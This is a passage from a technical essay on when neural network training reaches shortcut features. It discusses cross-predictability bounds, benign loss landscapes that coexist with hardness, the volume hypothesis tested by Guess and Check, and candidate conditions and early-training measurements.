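Here J measures how far the same network would move if the labels were set by coin flips. CP, the cross-predictability, is the average squared correlation between two target functions drawn at random from the class. If the target is the product of 50 inputs out of 100, CP is about 10⁻²⁹. With enormous batches, the bound then stays close to one half, so the network does little better than guessing, unless J/σ is also enormous. With a batch size of m = 1, the bound usually exceeds 1 and so rules out nothing. Batch size can therefore determine which solutions training can reach, apart from its effect on noise near a minimum.

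In practice, nobody starts training from weights that encode a learning algorithm. For ordinary Gaussian starts, Abbe and Sandon conjecture a condition under which both gradient descent and SGD fail in any polynomial number of steps. The condition is that the average squared correlation between the target and the output of a randomly initialised network shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as the number of inputs n grows. A proof would supply part of a general condition by identifying core rules that training cannot learn from the usual start, but it would not show that training reaches the shortcut instead.

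### Good geometry without fast arrival

Knowing that the loss has no bad local minima is not enough to predict whether training will get stuck at a shortcut. Without such minima, some path always leads further down from a network that follows the shortcut and gets the minority examples wrong. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a path can exist without being of any practical use.

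Tree tensor networks arrange their trainable parts in a tree. Each part combines the outputs of the parts below it through a map that is linear in each output separately, as multiplication is. If the tree is a single chain, the result is an ordinary deep linear network. With branches, the network can compute any logical formula in which each variable appears once, including the parity of any set of inputs. A classical result on parities therefore implies that full-batch gradient descent with limited precision cannot learn every such formula in a polynomial number of steps.

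Yet Furman and colleagues show that the loss has a favourable shape for every target the network can represent, assuming squared error averaged over all possible inputs. They call a setting of the weights minimum-norm if no other setting computes the same function with a smaller norm. Every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum, with zero loss. The restriction to minimum-norm settings is mild, because gradient flow that starts at one stays among them. From any other setting that does not compute the target, a continuous path still leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. Furman and colleagues checked their main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

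Training can slow down near a flat saddle, a point where the gradient is zero although the loss is lower at some nearby points. Furman and colleagues prove that every point with zero gradient is either a global minimum or a point where the network uses only part of its capacity. For the parity of n inputs, they analyse one such point, at which all the trainable entries equal ½. Within a small distance r of it, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). With 64 inputs, halving r divides this limit by about 8.6 billion, compared with 4 at an ordinary saddle.

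The theorem therefore shows that the absence of bad local minima does not guarantee that training will find the structured solution. It is less direct evidence about shortcuts. Furman and colleagues do not prove that training from a random start passes near the flat saddle. All inputs are equally likely in their setting, so no single input can act as a shortcut for parity. Networks also learn many practical tasks quickly, which suggests that those tasks lack whatever property makes parity hard. Furman and colleagues present their model as a way to identify that property.

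### Path or volume

In all these arguments, the path of training matters. According to the volume hypothesis, it hardly does, because networks generalise well when good solutions fill most of the weight space that fits the data, and any reasonable optimiser will probably reach one. If this were true of shortcuts, we could ignore the training dynamics and consider only how much of that space each kind of solution fills.

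Guess and Check tests the volume hypothesis directly by drawing random weights until a draw fits the training data. In linear regression, it agrees exactly with gradient flow started from independent Gaussian weights. Gradient flow ends at the nearest weights that fit the data perfectly, and these endpoints have the same distribution as the random draws that fit perfectly. In the single-example problem with a shortcut of size 2 and a core feature of size 1, both methods produce a model that follows the shortcut 63% of the time when the random weights have a standard deviation of 1, and 99.96% of the time when it is 0.1. So even where the hypothesis is exactly right, "volume" has no meaning until we choose a distribution for the weights.

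In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis on recovering a low-rank matrix from too few measurements. Their model is a product of weight matrices, with or without a non-linear activation between them. With activations such as tanh, or with no activation, they prove that Guess and Check does worse on new measurements as the network gets wider, and in the limit does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

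In a very wide network, the entries of the product matrix become independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting the training measurements gives no information about measurements in perpendicular directions. By an earlier theorem, gradient descent from small initial weights does generalise in the two-layer linear version of this task, so the optimiser matters there.

Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so if the true matrix has rank one, a random draw that fits the training data will probably also fit the unseen data. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of failure falls at least as fast as one over the depth, but only for linear networks whose product matrix is rescaled to a fixed norm. In experiments with 5-by-5 matrices and 15 measurements, Guess and Check got worse with width and better with depth, consistent with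 the theorems. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh units, but less well with leaky ReLU units, which the theorems do not cover.

Experiments on ordinary networks have given conflicting results. Alexander and colleagues recount that one group found Guess and Check generalised about as well as gradient descent. Another group attributed that result to flaws in the comparison and found that gradient descent generalised better, especially in wide networks.

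These results weaken Truong and Truong's argument from simplicity bias. Part of that argument depends on training sampling the weight space in roughly the same proportions as random draws, which it does not do in wide matrix factorisation. In deep networks, volume may better predict which solutions training finds, but there it favours low-rank solutions, so it would favour a shortcut if the shortcut had the lower rank.

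### A condition must mention the second distribution

The same feature can be a shortcut for one choice of the second distribution Q and a core feature for another. So even someone who overcame all these difficulties and could predict the final weights from the training data, the architecture, the optimiser and the initial weights would also need to know Q to say whether the network had reached a shortcut.

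A condition that depends only on the training data would give the same result in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. Truong and Truong's Definition 2.1 avoids this problem by referring to the true mechanism that generated the data. But different mechanisms can generate the same training set, so the mechanism is extra information, as Q is.

This obstacle is easier to get around than the others. We can first ask, without using Q, which feature the network comes to rely on, and then use Q to decide whether that feature is a shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi's condition already has this form, since it would still hold if we swapped the names "core" and "shortcut". The argument does rule out any proof that training favors shortcuts as such. Training can favor features that are large, common or linear, but whether those are shortcuts depends on the conditions in which people use the network.

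### Forms that an answer could still take

Truong and Truong ask for tight conditions, meaning ones that hold exactly when a shortcut is accessible, especially for deep networks trained without explicit regularisation. The hardness results are a greater obstacle to finding tight conditions than to finding merely sufficient ones. A sufficient condition can be easy to check because it can be inconclusive on specially constructed data.

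Some results cover only one architecture and one family of data, including LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem and Fazla and Hashemi's condition for the start of training. Restricting the family excludes the constructed cases and lets proofs use facts that fail in general, such as the exact score for diagonal networks. But each new architecture may need a new proof, and a small change can put the data outside the family.

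Many of the bad cases depend on particular starting weights. If those weights are rare, we can ignore them when bounding the probability that gradient descent reaches the shortcut from a random start. This does not work in Razin and Cohen's problem, where half of all starts are bad. If a network takes little compute to train, we can also estimate the probability by experiment. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 independent runs are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the network's size. However, the estimate applies only to the exact setup used in those runs.

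A measurement early in training could warn of a shortcut before the run is finished, but it would not explain why training reaches one. Truong and Truong propose watching the norm of the final classification layer. In their border experiments with moderate weight decay, this norm fell by 45% from its peak, while the norm of the first convolutional layer fell by 31%. They take a fall in the final layer's norm as a sign that the network is partway through leaving the shortcut. This is doubtful, because in the same experiments the networks whose norms fell most had the lowest accuracy on pictures without borders.

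Measurements of what the network represents may work better than measurements of its weights. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* supports using a fall in the entropy of the representations, based on a control experiment with matched norms, but this signal concerns the end of the delay, when a network stops relying on memorisation. The closest candidate for the beginning is the availability measure that Lim and colleagues computed after 1,000 steps, but it pointed to the wrong feature when they shrank the birds in Waterbirds.

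No quick measurement can give the right answer for every run of unlimited length, unless every PSPACE problem can be solved quickly. But a measurement would only need to work for the networks and data that people use, and experiments would have to show whether it does.
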